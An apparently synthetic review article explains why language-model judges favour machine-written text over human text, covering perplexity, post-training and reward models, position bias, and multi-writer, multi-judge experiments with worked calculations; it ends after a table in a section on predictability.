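# Why Language Models Favor Machine-Written Text

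## The preference and four explanations for it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to choose machine-written text over human-written text more often than people do. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, showed five models two descriptions of the same product, one from an online shop and one from OpenAI's GPT-4, and asked which product to recommend. On average, the models picked the GPT-4 version 89% of the time. Human research assistants, who did not know which text came from a machine, picked it 36% of the time. Three of the five models came from companies other than OpenAI, so models favoring their own output cannot fully explain the 89% average.

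Developers now use language models to rank chatbots, select training data and grade answers that nobody has time to read. A model in this role is called a judge, and the model whose text it evaluates is called the writer model.

### Three layers of preference

A raw figure such as 89% can combine three kinds of preference. Shared preference is the tendency of judges from different developers to all favor machine-written text over human-written text. Family preference is the extra preference a judge has for text from a related model, such as another size or version from the same developer. Own-model preference is how much more a judge favors its own text than other judges favor that same text.

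Suppose people choose a model's product descriptions over human ones 50% of the time. Models from other companies choose them 70% of the time, a smaller model from the same family 74%, and the model itself 78%. The shared preference is then 20 points, the family preference 4 points and the own-model preference 8 points.

This comparison keeps the text the same and changes only the judge, because differences in answer quality can otherwise be mistaken for bias or hide it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge one another's answers. Qwen's answers were stronger and Yi's weaker, so comparing how each judge treated its own family with how it treated the others made Qwen look heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi not biased at all. When the researchers compared different judges on the same answers, Qwen and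 Yi showed the same family preference, 7.6 points, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4.

The size of each layer depends on the judge and the task. In *Play Favorites* (2025), the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own output, while Llama 3 8B marked its own output down. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models judging medical answers favored answers from other models in their family about as much as their own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) put own-model preference at 1.9 points for the product, paper and film descriptions in the Laurito experiments, too small to tell from zero. The gap between models and people on GPT-4's product text was 41 to 59 points, so an explanation that covers only own-model preference leaves nearly all of it unexplained. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares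 the interest.

### How a judge gives a verdict

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Pairwise judging makes use of this. The prompt contains a question, two texts under the labels A and B, and a request to name the better one. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, let each judge write an explanation and then read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the point where the verdict comes:

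score of A = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If "A" gets a probability of 0.6 and "B" gets 0.2, text A scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The researchers then swapped the two texts and asked again. If the same text, now in slot B, scores 0.40, its final score is the average of the two, 0.575.

The swap controls for position bias, a judge's tendency to choose the first or the second option regardless of content. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of model judges, most judges favored the first answer. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), swapping the order of two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%.

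Averaging over both orders stops position bias from helping either text, but it also makes a real preference look weaker. In an example from Laurito and colleagues, a judge picks the first item 80% of the time because of position bias, and picks the machine-written text in 90% of the remaining cases. Over both orders the position-biased choices split evenly, so the machine-written text wins 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time, rather than 90%.

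A judge may reverse its verdict because it is unsure rather than because of position bias. If it independently picks its preferred text with probability p each time, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Gemma reversed itself on 78.8% of pairs, so Awuni and colleagues could rule out this kind of noise as the whole cause. A judge that chose the first option about 88% of the time, regardless of the text, would reverse itself at that rate.

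Many newer judges show little position bias. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of identical texts and found a bias of at most 0.04, on a scale where 1 means always picking the first. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position bias had almost vanished from the 2026 language models it tested. But there are exceptions, so it is not yet safe to judge pairs in only one order. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries, and in 794 of them it chose the second option both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs.

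### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given model. It is the exponential of the text's average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. The table shows the calculation for the sentence "This lamp saves energy", counting each word as one token and using invented probabilities.

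| Token | Model 1: p | Model 1: ln p | Model 2: p | Model 2: ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.25 | −1.386 |
| lamp | 0.625 | −0.470 | 0.3125 | −1.163 |
| saves | 0.25 | −1.386 | 0.10 | −2.303 |
| energy | 0.80 | −0.223 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| Average of ln p | | −0.693 | | −1.386 |
| Perplexity | | 2 | | 4 |

The gap is realistic. Awuni and colleagues measured an average log-probability of −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

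Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the same sentence can be more predictable for one model than for another. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model because it consists of tokens to which the model gave high probability. Wataoka and colleagues found this in every judge whose probabilities they could get. But a text can also have low perplexity because it is bland enough for any model to predict. To isolate what is peculiar to one model, *One Bias After Another* (2026) subtracts the text's average predictability across a panel of other models.

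### Post-training and reward models

A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model responds with George W. Bush, then goes off topic, mentioning the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

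The difference comes from post-training, which turns a base model trained on next-word prediction into an assistant. Lambert divides post-training into three kinds. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference fine-tuning moves it toward answers people prefer, and Lambert describes this kind as largely about style. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on tasks whose results a program can check.

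Preference fine-tuning starts from preference data: pairs of responses marked with which one a person or a model judged better. Developers often use these pairs to train a reward model, which reads a response and returns a single score, r. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

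P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. Post-training then uses the reward model to push the assistant toward responses with high scores.

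This procedure can turn a mild human preference into a consistent bonus. Suppose raters choosing between two equally good answers pick the one with a bulleted list 60% of the time. A reward model that fits those choices scores the answer with the list higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The assistant in training can then gain 0.41 points on every answer by always writing lists, including where no rater would have wanted one.

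"Assistant style" here means the traits common in chatbot prose, such as even tone, explicit structure, lists, completeness and polish. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines five traits that are frequent in machine-written text and that reward models and judges can overvalue: length, structure, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user.

### Four explanations

According to the familiarity explanation, judges rate a text higher because it is predictable to them. Wataoka and colleagues proposed it after sorting pairs of responses by their difference in perplexity. Most of their judges favored the more predictable response, several of them more strongly than people did, and for most judges it made little difference whether the response was their own. Own-model preference would then be a by-product of how predictable a judge's own text is to it. The family preference in the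 Awuni experiment also shrank by 61% once the analysis accounted for predictability. The researchers stress that this is a correlation, and some common cause could make a text both easy to predict and good. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares outputs of similarly low perplexity and still finds that judges favored their own, clearly on a coding benchmark and barely on a medical one.

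The self-recognition explanation claims that judges favor a text because they detect, in some sense, that they wrote it. Panickssery and colleagues tested this, using "self-recognition" to mean only that a model can tell its own text from other text, which doesn't require any notion of itself. GPT-4 could do this with 73.5% accuracy without special training. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries better, own-model preference increased too. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a clue by having ten judges score sets of story constraints that models had picked from a common pool. Without author labels, own-model preference disappeared. With labels, judges raised scores for selections marked as their own and lowered scores for the rest, even when the labels were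 false. Information about authorship can therefore change a verdict, but it is still unclear how often judges pick up that information from the text alone.

According to the learned-style explanation, post-training gives different models similar standards of good prose, and machine-written text meets them, so a judge can prefer such text without recognizing who wrote it. Judges in *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) preferred machine-written summaries to human ones even when another model had written them. The paper suggests this is because models with quite different training share a stylistic marker. Soumik tested one element of style by presenting the same content as plain prose and with markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold type). On a sample of 30 pairs, four of five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, close to the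 57% average of two human annotators.

According to the reward-model explanation, the shared style and the preference for it come from reward models and the ratings used to train them. This explains where a learned style comes from, so it can be true alongside the learned-style explanation. The learned-style explanation could also be true without it, if models picked up their common style by imitating similar example answers. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that existing reward models were much worse at identifying the better of two stories when a human wrote the better one and a machine wrote the other than when machines wrote both. Reward models also slightly favor text from the family of the base model they were built on, according to *RewardBench 2* (2025). However, a particular model's style seems to have little effect on their rankings. In *One Bias After Another*, it accounts for about 1%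 of the variation in reward rankings on average, though for 4% to 16% in individual cases.

These explanations are hard to separate because one process can contribute to several of them. Post-training that rewards lists also makes lists more probable, so a judge may rate assistant style highly and assign it high probability for the same reason. The mathematics of preference training directly links a text's probability to its reward. A judge could even recognize its own writing by its low perplexity.

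### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen when a judge compares a human-written text with a machine-written one, and when someone rewrites a text in another style without changing its content.

| Explanation | Rival is the judge's own text | Rival is a sibling model's text | Rival is another vendor's text | Style changes, content stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Strong preference for the rival | Preference, usually somewhat weaker | Preference only if the rival is more predictable to the judge than the human text | Verdict follows perplexity, whether or not the new style is polished |
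| Self-recognition | Preference, stronger in judges that recognize their text better | None, unless the judge mistakes the text for its own | None, unless the judge mistakes the text for its own | Preference fades if the rewrite hides the author |
| Learned style | Preference | About the same preference | About the same, if that vendor's model writes in assistant style | Human text gains from assistant style; machine text loses without it |
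| Reward model | Preference | Preference, stronger if siblings share ratings or a reward model | Preference, as far as vendors' reward models pay for the same traits | As for learned style, with reward-model scores moving the same way |

Text from other vendors' models is the most useful for telling the explanations apart. If self-recognition means that judges favor only text they recognize as their own, it gives a Llama or Qwen judge no reason to choose GPT-4's product descriptions. It could still explain that choice if judges often mistake other writers' text for their own. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, when shown a single summary, tended to call it their own regardless of who wrote it. But this error would produce a shared preference for machine text only if judges made it more often with other machines' text than with human text.

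Rewriting a text in a different style can distinguish familiarity from learned style as an explanation only if the two don't rise or fall together. Turning plain prose into standard chatbot prose will probably both lower its perplexity and add the rewarded traits, so a preference for the rewrite would fit either explanation. A polished text in an unusual format would be a better test.

### The rival account: real quality

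Machine-written text might be better than human-written text, in which case a judge that prefers it is correct and none of the four explanations is needed. Every study of the preference has to rule out this possibility, usually by asking people which text is better.

*Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), by the team that ran the product experiment, defines the bias as the amount by which models' preference for machine-written text exceeds people's. Any real advantage in the writing should also show up in human choices, so the human rate plausibly limits how much of the models' preference quality can explain. This reasoning is reasonable for product descriptions, which are meant to inform human buyers. It is weaker for scientific abstracts, where a hurried reader may miss an error or an omission. The human baseline also came from only 13 research assistants.

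Wataoka and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts as a judge with human verdicts. GPT-4's verdict matched people's 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to a rival's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's. Better writing by GPT-4 does not readily explain this gap, because the comparison already separates the pairs by which answer people thought was better.

A judge's uncertainty can still look like bias. Judges make many mistakes on hard items, and some of those mistakes favor their own answers. A researcher may count these as own-model preference, even though the judge would have made them just as often if another model had written the answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reruns four earlier studies with a matched control group and attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured own-model preference to this uncertainty. Uncertainty is less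 likely to explain the shared preference, because an unsure judge would pick each text closer to half the time, and the models in the product experiment chose GPT-4's text 89% of the time.

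## Experiments that pair several writers with several judges

An experiment with one writer model and one judge can't show whether the judge favors machine text in general or only that writer's text. Separating the two possibilities requires several writers and several judges, with every judge reading every writer's work. Laurito and colleagues used the same five models in both roles: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. This gives 25 writer-judge pairs, including five in which a model judges its own text.

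### Products, papers and films

The judges chose between descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had a human description (the shop's listing, the paper's abstract or a plot summary from Wikipedia) and one from each model. A judge saw the human description and one machine description, in both orders, and had to recommend a product, pick a paper for a literature review or pick a film to buy. The judges were never asked about the writing, so a judge that keeps picking the machine version is judging the item by the prose that describes it.

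The writer models received different source material for products, papers and films. For products, they received the title and a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human listing. For papers, they received the full text without the abstract, along with a word limit, because otherwise the machine abstracts were two to three times as long as the human ones. For films, they received only the title and year and had to recall the plot. The human and machine versions of a product listing or abstract therefore drew on much the same facts, but a machine-written plot summary could contain more or fewer facts than the human one, or incorrect ones.

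The 13 research assistants, six for each dataset, made the same choices but read only the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Items | Writer model | People choosing the machine text | Models choosing the machine text | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
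| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

For product listings, people and models disagree about whether the human or machine version is better. For GPT-4's abstracts and plot summaries, they agree, but the models' preference is stronger. For GPT-3.5's plot summaries, there is no gap between people and models. The strength of the models' preference for machine-written text therefore depends on the writer and the kind of text, and a good explanation should account for why it is so much stronger for product listings than for film plots. Laurito and colleagues did not measure how the human and machine texts differed in style, though they name this as a next step.

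The human rates also depend on how one counts undecided answers. The assistants could say that they had no preference, and the 2024 preprint by Laurito and colleagues counts those answers against the machine text. The assistants chose GPT-3.5's product description 94 times out of 322, which gives the 29% in the table. For the models, the researchers left out answers that contained no clear choice. Leaving out the undecided human answers as well raises 29% to 34%, still far below 66%. The change matters more for GPT-3.5's abstracts, where the human rate in the preprint rises from 46% to 53%. The eight judges in that version averaged 58%, so the gap shrinks from 12 points to 5, which is only weak evidence of a difference between the models and the assistants.

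The preprint also tested whether sales language explained the preference for machine-written product descriptions. The first prompt asked for text that would attract buyers, and the results sounded overstated next to the human listings. A second prompt dropped that request. Averaged over the eight judges, GPT-4's descriptions won 83% of the time with either prompt, and GPT-3.5's fell from 67% to 61%, so sales language explains little of the preference.

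### Halo effect, social prejudice or style

Laurito and colleagues interpret their results as a kind of halo effect, in which reading machine prose improves a judge's opinion of whatever the prose describes, for no good reason. They also suggest that ordinary social prejudice against some of the human writers could explain the preference. Human writing can carry traces of the writer's class, race, gender or nationality, which can trigger prejudices that language models have learned. Machine prose mostly lacks these traces, so a judge might prefer it even if nothing else about it were special. The researchers think both explanations probably contribute.

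They did not test the alternative explanation. If it is correct, machine text should have no advantage over human text without such traces. It seems unlikely to be the main cause here, because shop listings, abstracts and Wikipedia plot summaries are all fairly impersonal, though non-native English could show up in any of them.

*Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025), a letter to the journal, raised two objections. First, the judges were not told who had written each text, so they may have reacted to surface regularities of style rather than to authorship. Second, human text, especially by amateurs, may be less polished, in which case part of the "bias" is a response to quality. Yu asked for a comparison with expert human writing.

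Kulveit and colleagues replied that experts had typically written the product descriptions and abstracts, since online sellers often hire professionals, and academics work hard on their abstracts. This argument is about sellers and academics in general, and they gave no evidence about who wrote these 109 listings. They largely accepted Yu's description of the role of style. The judges may well respond to regularities typical of AI writing and, through a halo effect, favor the item itself. They still call this a fault, because a listing's style is no evidence of the product's quality. Both sides ended up near the learned-style explanation, but neither had tested it experimentally.

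### Splitting a choice rate into its parts

If judges favored only text they had written themselves, the five combinations in which a model judges its own text would stand out from the other twenty. Żatuchin tested this with the original data: 21,828 valid choices, from which all 75 published rates (25 for each kind of item) could be rebuilt. The analysis splits each rate into four parts plus noise:

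share choosing the machine text = overall mean + writer effect + judge effect + own-model term

The writer effect is how much judges overall favor a given model's text. The judge effect is how much a given judge favors machine text, whichever model wrote it. The own-model term applies only when the writer and judge are the same model. Suppose judges choose machine text 70% of the time on average, a particular writer adds 10 points to that rate, and a particular judge adds 3. The formula predicts 83% for that pair. If the writer and judge are the same model and the observed rate is 85%, the remaining 2 points are own-model preference or noise.

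In a full table of this kind, the own-model term is the average of the five own-text cells minus the average of the other twenty. Each model appears once as writer and once as judge in the own-text cells, and four times in each role in the others. A popular writer or a lenient judge therefore raises both averages equally and does not change the difference between them.

| Items | Average rate, own text | Average rate, other models' text | Own-model term in points | p |
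|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 | 0.24 |
| Papers | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 | 0.74 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 | 0.07 |
| All three together | | | +1.9 | 0.14 |

The p-values come from shuffling which writer counts as each judge's "self". Of the 120 ways to match the five judges to the five writers, 17 give a combined term at least as large as the true matching does. The 95% interval for the combined term runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points.

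On products, all five model judges chose GPT-4's text between 77% and 95% of the time and GPT-3.5's between 55% and 76%. Every judge was 26 to 59 points above the human rate. Llama and Qwen favored the OpenAI models' text about as often as the OpenAI models did.

This design could have missed a small own-model preference. Żatuchin calculates a 97% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points in the combined data, and an 80% chance of detecting one of 3.4 points. An effect of 5 points is therefore very unlikely, but one of 2 or 3 points could easily exist. The film data are the weakest part, with only a 42% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, and also the noisiest. When GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's plot summaries, three runs of the same test gave 54%, 66% and 70%, and the number of answers without a clear choice rose from 22 to 142 out of 500.

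This noise also matters for reading other studies. The rates differ from cell to cell about four times as much as random sampling would make them, so thousands of choices by five models carry much less information than the same number of independent choices would. An analysis that treats every choice as independent makes the own-model term in the same data look highly significant (z = 3.9). Adding models helps more than adding choices. Żatuchin estimates that eight models with 200 choices per cell can detect a 5-point effect slightly better than five models with 3,000.

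Position bias can create or hide own-model preference in a single judge. Presentation order determined Llama 3.1 70B's choice in 72% of the pairs that contained its own product descriptions, but in only 26% of the pairs with other models' descriptions. This lowered its rate of choosing its own text from 83% to 63% and made it appear biased against its own writing. When pairs decided by order were excluded, it favored its own text by 2 points. Mixtral appeared to favor its own text by 12 points, but almost none of that preference remained after the same exclusion. This check covers only four judge-and-dataset combinations because the necessary records exist for only some of the runs.

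GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are the only two models in the set that share a developer. Their family preference was slightly negative, at −2.2 points, but one pair of models is too few to confirm or rule out an effect of a few points.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiments used one prompt for writing and one for choosing with each kind of item. Żatuchin's company has a stake in whether models prefer the same texts, because if they do, a business needs only one text for all of them. But anyone can recompute the figures from the public data.

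### Where judges seem to favor their own text

The clearest sign of an own-model effect in a table of this kind comes from a different task, question answering. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave a model a question and two passages, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a language model. The passages led to different answers, only one of which was right, and the researchers recorded which passage the model's answer came from. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 each served as writer and as reader.

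The models relied heavily on the machine-written passage even when it was wrong. In one set of questions, only the Wikipedia passage supported the right answer, and each model had answered correctly when it saw that passage alone. When a passage the model had written itself was added, no model got more than about 22% right. The models also leaned toward passages by other models, though usually less than toward their own. Only the smaller Llama 2 differed, relying most on passages by the larger Llama 2.

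Tan and colleagues measure this lean on a scale from −1 (always the retrieved passage) to 1 (always the machine-written one):

lean = (G − R) / (G + R)

G and R are the shares of answers that match the machine-written and the retrieved passage. Żatuchin's method gives an own-model term of 0.148 on this scale. The lean equals twice the machine passage's share of the matched answers, minus one, so the term must be halved, to about 7 percentage points, to compare it with the product experiment. Converted in the same way, the readers followed their own passages 80% of the time, passages by the other model in their family 78%, and passages from the other family 70%. A large part of what looks like own-model preference could therefore be family preference. With only four models, the evidence for either is weak.

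Żatuchin suggests a reason why the two experiments differ. A model writes its passage from memory, so the passage repeats what the model already believes, whereas a product description does not. The model may therefore follow the passage because it matches that belief, not because of how it is written.

A test by Tan and colleagues suggests that this explanation, though plausible, is not the main cause. They asked each model the questions without any passage and kept only those where the model's own answer matched neither passage. The preference for machine-written passages barely changed. We can also use their figures to check the extra preference for a model's own passages, in the case where GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama 2 read each other's passages. On one of the two question sets, this extra preference was 6.5 points with all questions and about 6 with the filtered ones.

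Two other features of the design are harder to correct for. The researchers had to select questions separately for each combination of reader and writer, so a model's own passages and other models' passages were not tested on the same set of questions. The comparison therefore did not keep the text the same while changing only the judge. The retrieved passages were also at a disadvantage, because search systems cut articles into pieces of about 100 words, often mid-sentence or mid-thought. Much of the apparent preference for machine-written text was due to its being complete. When the researchers cut the machine-written passages in the same way, GPT-3.5's rate of following them fell from 88% to 74% and the larger Llama 2's from 80% to 61%.

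*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. Nine models each wrote a new version of the short summary at the top, working from the rest of the résumé, and then chose between their own summary and the human one. After controls for length, tone, wording and overlap with the rest of the résumé, the five larger models in the main comparison chose their own summaries about 84% to 91% of the time. The paper reports these results as biases of 67% to 82%, which are the differences between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human one.

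Some of this preference is probably a response to the information in the model's summaries. The writer model had read the full résumé, while the judges saw only the two summaries. In one published sample, the applicant wrote about a friendly attitude and solving network issues. GPT-4 Turbo's version lists a degree, two languages and top customer satisfaction ratings, and a human recruiter might well pick it too.

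Two checks address this. In one, the models only reworded the human summary and had to keep its content. This weakened the preference, but most judges still showed it. In the other, human annotators chose between the summaries, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each kept choosing their own text in cases where the annotators preferred the human version. Each comparison had only three annotators, with 30 pairs each. The checks make it hard to attribute the whole preference to content, but they don't establish its true size.

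The human summaries were also compared only with the judge's own text. The 84% to 91% therefore mixes a preference the models share with each model's preference for its own writing, and GPT-4o might have chosen DeepSeek's summaries over the human ones just as often. In the comparisons between models, both judges preferred DeepSeek's summaries. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own over GPT-4o's 64% of the time, but GPT-4o also chose DeepSeek's over its own about 70% of the time, so the 64% doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 prefers its own writing.

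DeepSeek-V3 chose its own summaries over Llama's about 85% of the time, while Llama chose DeepSeek's only 53% of the time. One or both judges may favor their own summaries. But Llama was also close to 50% when it compared its summaries with GPT-4o's, so it could have been choosing mostly by position. Xu and colleagues randomized the order, and under that design a judge that chooses mostly by position ends up near 50% whatever it reads. They showed each pair only once, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

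With the controls for wording, DeepSeek's preference for its own text fell to between 56% and 58%, and Llama's nearly vanished. Relative to the human annotators' choices, none of the three models had a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's. When the summaries were reworded, however, Llama favored its own text over GPT-4o's by a substantial margin. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judges favor text they recognize as their own, but they did not measure whether the judges could recognize their own summaries. An own-model effect that varies this much with the rival model and the writing method is unlikely to explain why nearly all the judges preferred machine text to human text.

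Two studies from 2026 examine own-model preference with stricter controls for quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers to 100 requests, then gave 20 other models pairs of answers with nearly equal scores. They compared how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders with how often it chose a given answer when other models had written both. Eight judges favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers and three were close to zero. Scores ranged from +31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an average under 2 points. These scores still include any general liking among judges for a model's style, because the method does not subtract other judges' preference for the same answers. *Are LLM Evaluators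 Really Narcissists?* used a control group in which another model's wrong or inferior answer replaced the judge's own wrong or inferior answer to the same question. This control accounted for about nine tenths of the apparent own-model preference, and about half of the earlier positive findings stayed statistically significant. The remaining preference was 20 points for Qwen2.5 72B on math problems, but −18 and −23 for GPT-4 on two sets of news summaries. Own-model preference is real in some judges, but its direction is not consistent across models.

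### Weak writers and weak judges

If judges choose machine text because it is better, the preference should fade when the writer is a weak model. *Blind to the Human Touch* includes a weak writer, Gemma 3 1B, which has about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This model and four others summarized 562 articles in about 100 words each. The researchers used only articles whose human summary had 95 to 105 words, so length should have little effect on the judgments. Nine judges with 1 to 12 billion parameters made more than 94,000 judgments, and a choice counted only if it stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries.

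The judges rarely chose the human summary. They preferred even the summaries by the one-billion-parameter model, and two quite different judges, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, treated that model's summaries in much the same way. It would be surprising if so small a model wrote better summaries than people did. But the study had no human raters and only one human summary per article, so its results don't show how much of the judges' preference people would share.

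The preference was also strongest when the two summaries had few words and phrases in common. To get pairs with more overlap, the researchers had two models rephrase the human summary while keeping its longer phrases. As the overlap grew, the judges' choices depended more on position, and at high overlap Mistral chose the machine version less than a quarter of the time. A machine's involvement in writing a text is therefore not enough to make judges prefer it. This fits a response to style, but it is weak evidence for any one explanation, since judges have little basis for choosing between two nearly identical texts.

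The only judge in this study without the usual pattern was Gemma 3 1B, and the only one in the résumé experiment was Llama 3.2 1B. In the 2024 preprint, Qwen1.5 4B chose machine text only 50% to 56% of the time, while larger judges mostly had a clear preference. A judge apparently needs some ability before it shows the preference. Position bias may also play a part. Qwen1.5 4B chose the first option 68% of the time when comparing products, which could hide some of any preference for machine text.

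### The size of each layer

The estimates below are in percentage points. They come from different tasks, so they give an order of magnitude and cannot be added together.

| Layer | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shared preference | 37 to 53 for products, 11 to 17 for papers, −1 to 12 for films | Average model rate minus human rate, from Laurito and colleagues |
| Family preference | 3.4 to 8.4 | Four families of open models, from Awuni and colleagues |
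| Own-model preference, average | 1.9, with an interval of −0.8 to 4.6 | Five models, from Żatuchin |
| Own-model preference, single judges | −23 to +31 | Twenty models, from Yang and colleagues, partly reflecting how popular each model's style is |

The shared preference for product text is by far the largest of these. Self-recognition could still cause this preference despite the small own-model term, because a judge that mistook all machine text for its own would favor all of it equally and have an own-model term of zero.

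These experiments vary who writes and who judges, but changing the writer also changes everything else about the text. GPT-4's listings may be more polished than the shop's, better organized, more complete, or more predictable to all five judges. Any of these differences would give GPT-4 a large writer effect. Familiarity can therefore explain the shared preference as well as learned style can, but only if GPT-4's text also has lower perplexity than human text for Llama and Qwen. None of the experiments with human-written rivals measured that.

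The product experiment also can't show whether post-training created the preference for machine text or whether the preference was there before. All five judges had gone through post-training, so there was no base model to compare them with.

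## What the mathematics of training predicts

Familiarity can explain why Llama and Qwen choose GPT-4's listings only if those listings have lower perplexity under these models and lower perplexity makes a model judge a text more favorably. The mathematics of training makes the first condition quite plausible but offers much less support for the second.

### Likely text and favorable verdicts

Next-word prediction adjusts a model q so that its training text becomes as probable as possible. It minimizes

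loss = −Σ ln q(text), added up over all training texts

This formula has no term for quality, so a clumsy phrase that appears all over the web can get a higher probability than an excellent sentence that nobody has written before.

The probability that a model answers "A" when asked to choose between two texts is different from the probability it assigns to text A. The first depends on what tends to follow such a request. A model can assign a high probability to a cliché and still answer that the other sentence is better, because people who write about prose often complain about clichés.

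Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that likelihood and quality are linked. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from an expert's behavior to the reward the expert was pursuing. Suppose the people who wrote the training text were near-optimal, meaning that the probability of their writing a text rose exponentially with its true reward. A text's log-probability then equals its reward, apart from a scaling factor and a term that depends only on the prompt, so a model that imitates these writers well has also learned their reward.

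The derivation is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on the premise. For web text, the premise amounts to assuming that people mostly write what is good. That assumption is more believable for sample answers written by careful writers.

Li and colleagues also had one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, pick the better response on a benchmark in two ways. It was right 70.2% of the time using its log-probabilities and 61.4% of the time when prompted as a pairwise judge. The difference was larger on chat questions, 84.7% against 55.1%, while on code both methods were close to chance. This model's log-probabilities therefore contain information about quality, although that information may come from post-training that went beyond next-word prediction. The different scores also show that the model's verdicts don't simply follow the likelihood of the texts, because then both methods would have picked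 the same responses.

The theory also covers prompted judges, but there it applies to the probability of the verdict itself. A judge is likely to answer "A" if good writers would have answered "A" at that point, regardless of how likely they were to write text A.

The familiarity explanation therefore also needs a reason why a judge would rate familiar text higher. The judge might have learned from reviews that people praise fluent, ordinary prose, or the raters in its post-training might have favored typical text.

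### When another model's text is the most predictable

It may seem obvious that a judge finds its own text the most predictable. In fact, a model from another company can write text that the judge predicts better. If writer p's text is read by judge q, its average cost in negative log-probability per token is

cost = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the writer's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the writer is even to a reader who knows the writer's exact probabilities. KL(p‖q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the unpredictability added by using the judge's probabilities instead. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. The total unpredictability of the judge's own text is therefore H(q), and another writer's text is more predictable to the judge whenever H(p) + KL(p‖q) is smaller than H(q).

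In a hypothetical language with only two words, the judge uses the first word 60% of the time, another vendor's model uses it 95% of the time, and a human writer uses it 40% of the time.

| Writer | Word probabilities | Entropy | Divergence from the judge | Total cost | Perplexity for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.96 |
| Another vendor's model | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 1.70 |
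| Human | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 2.13 |

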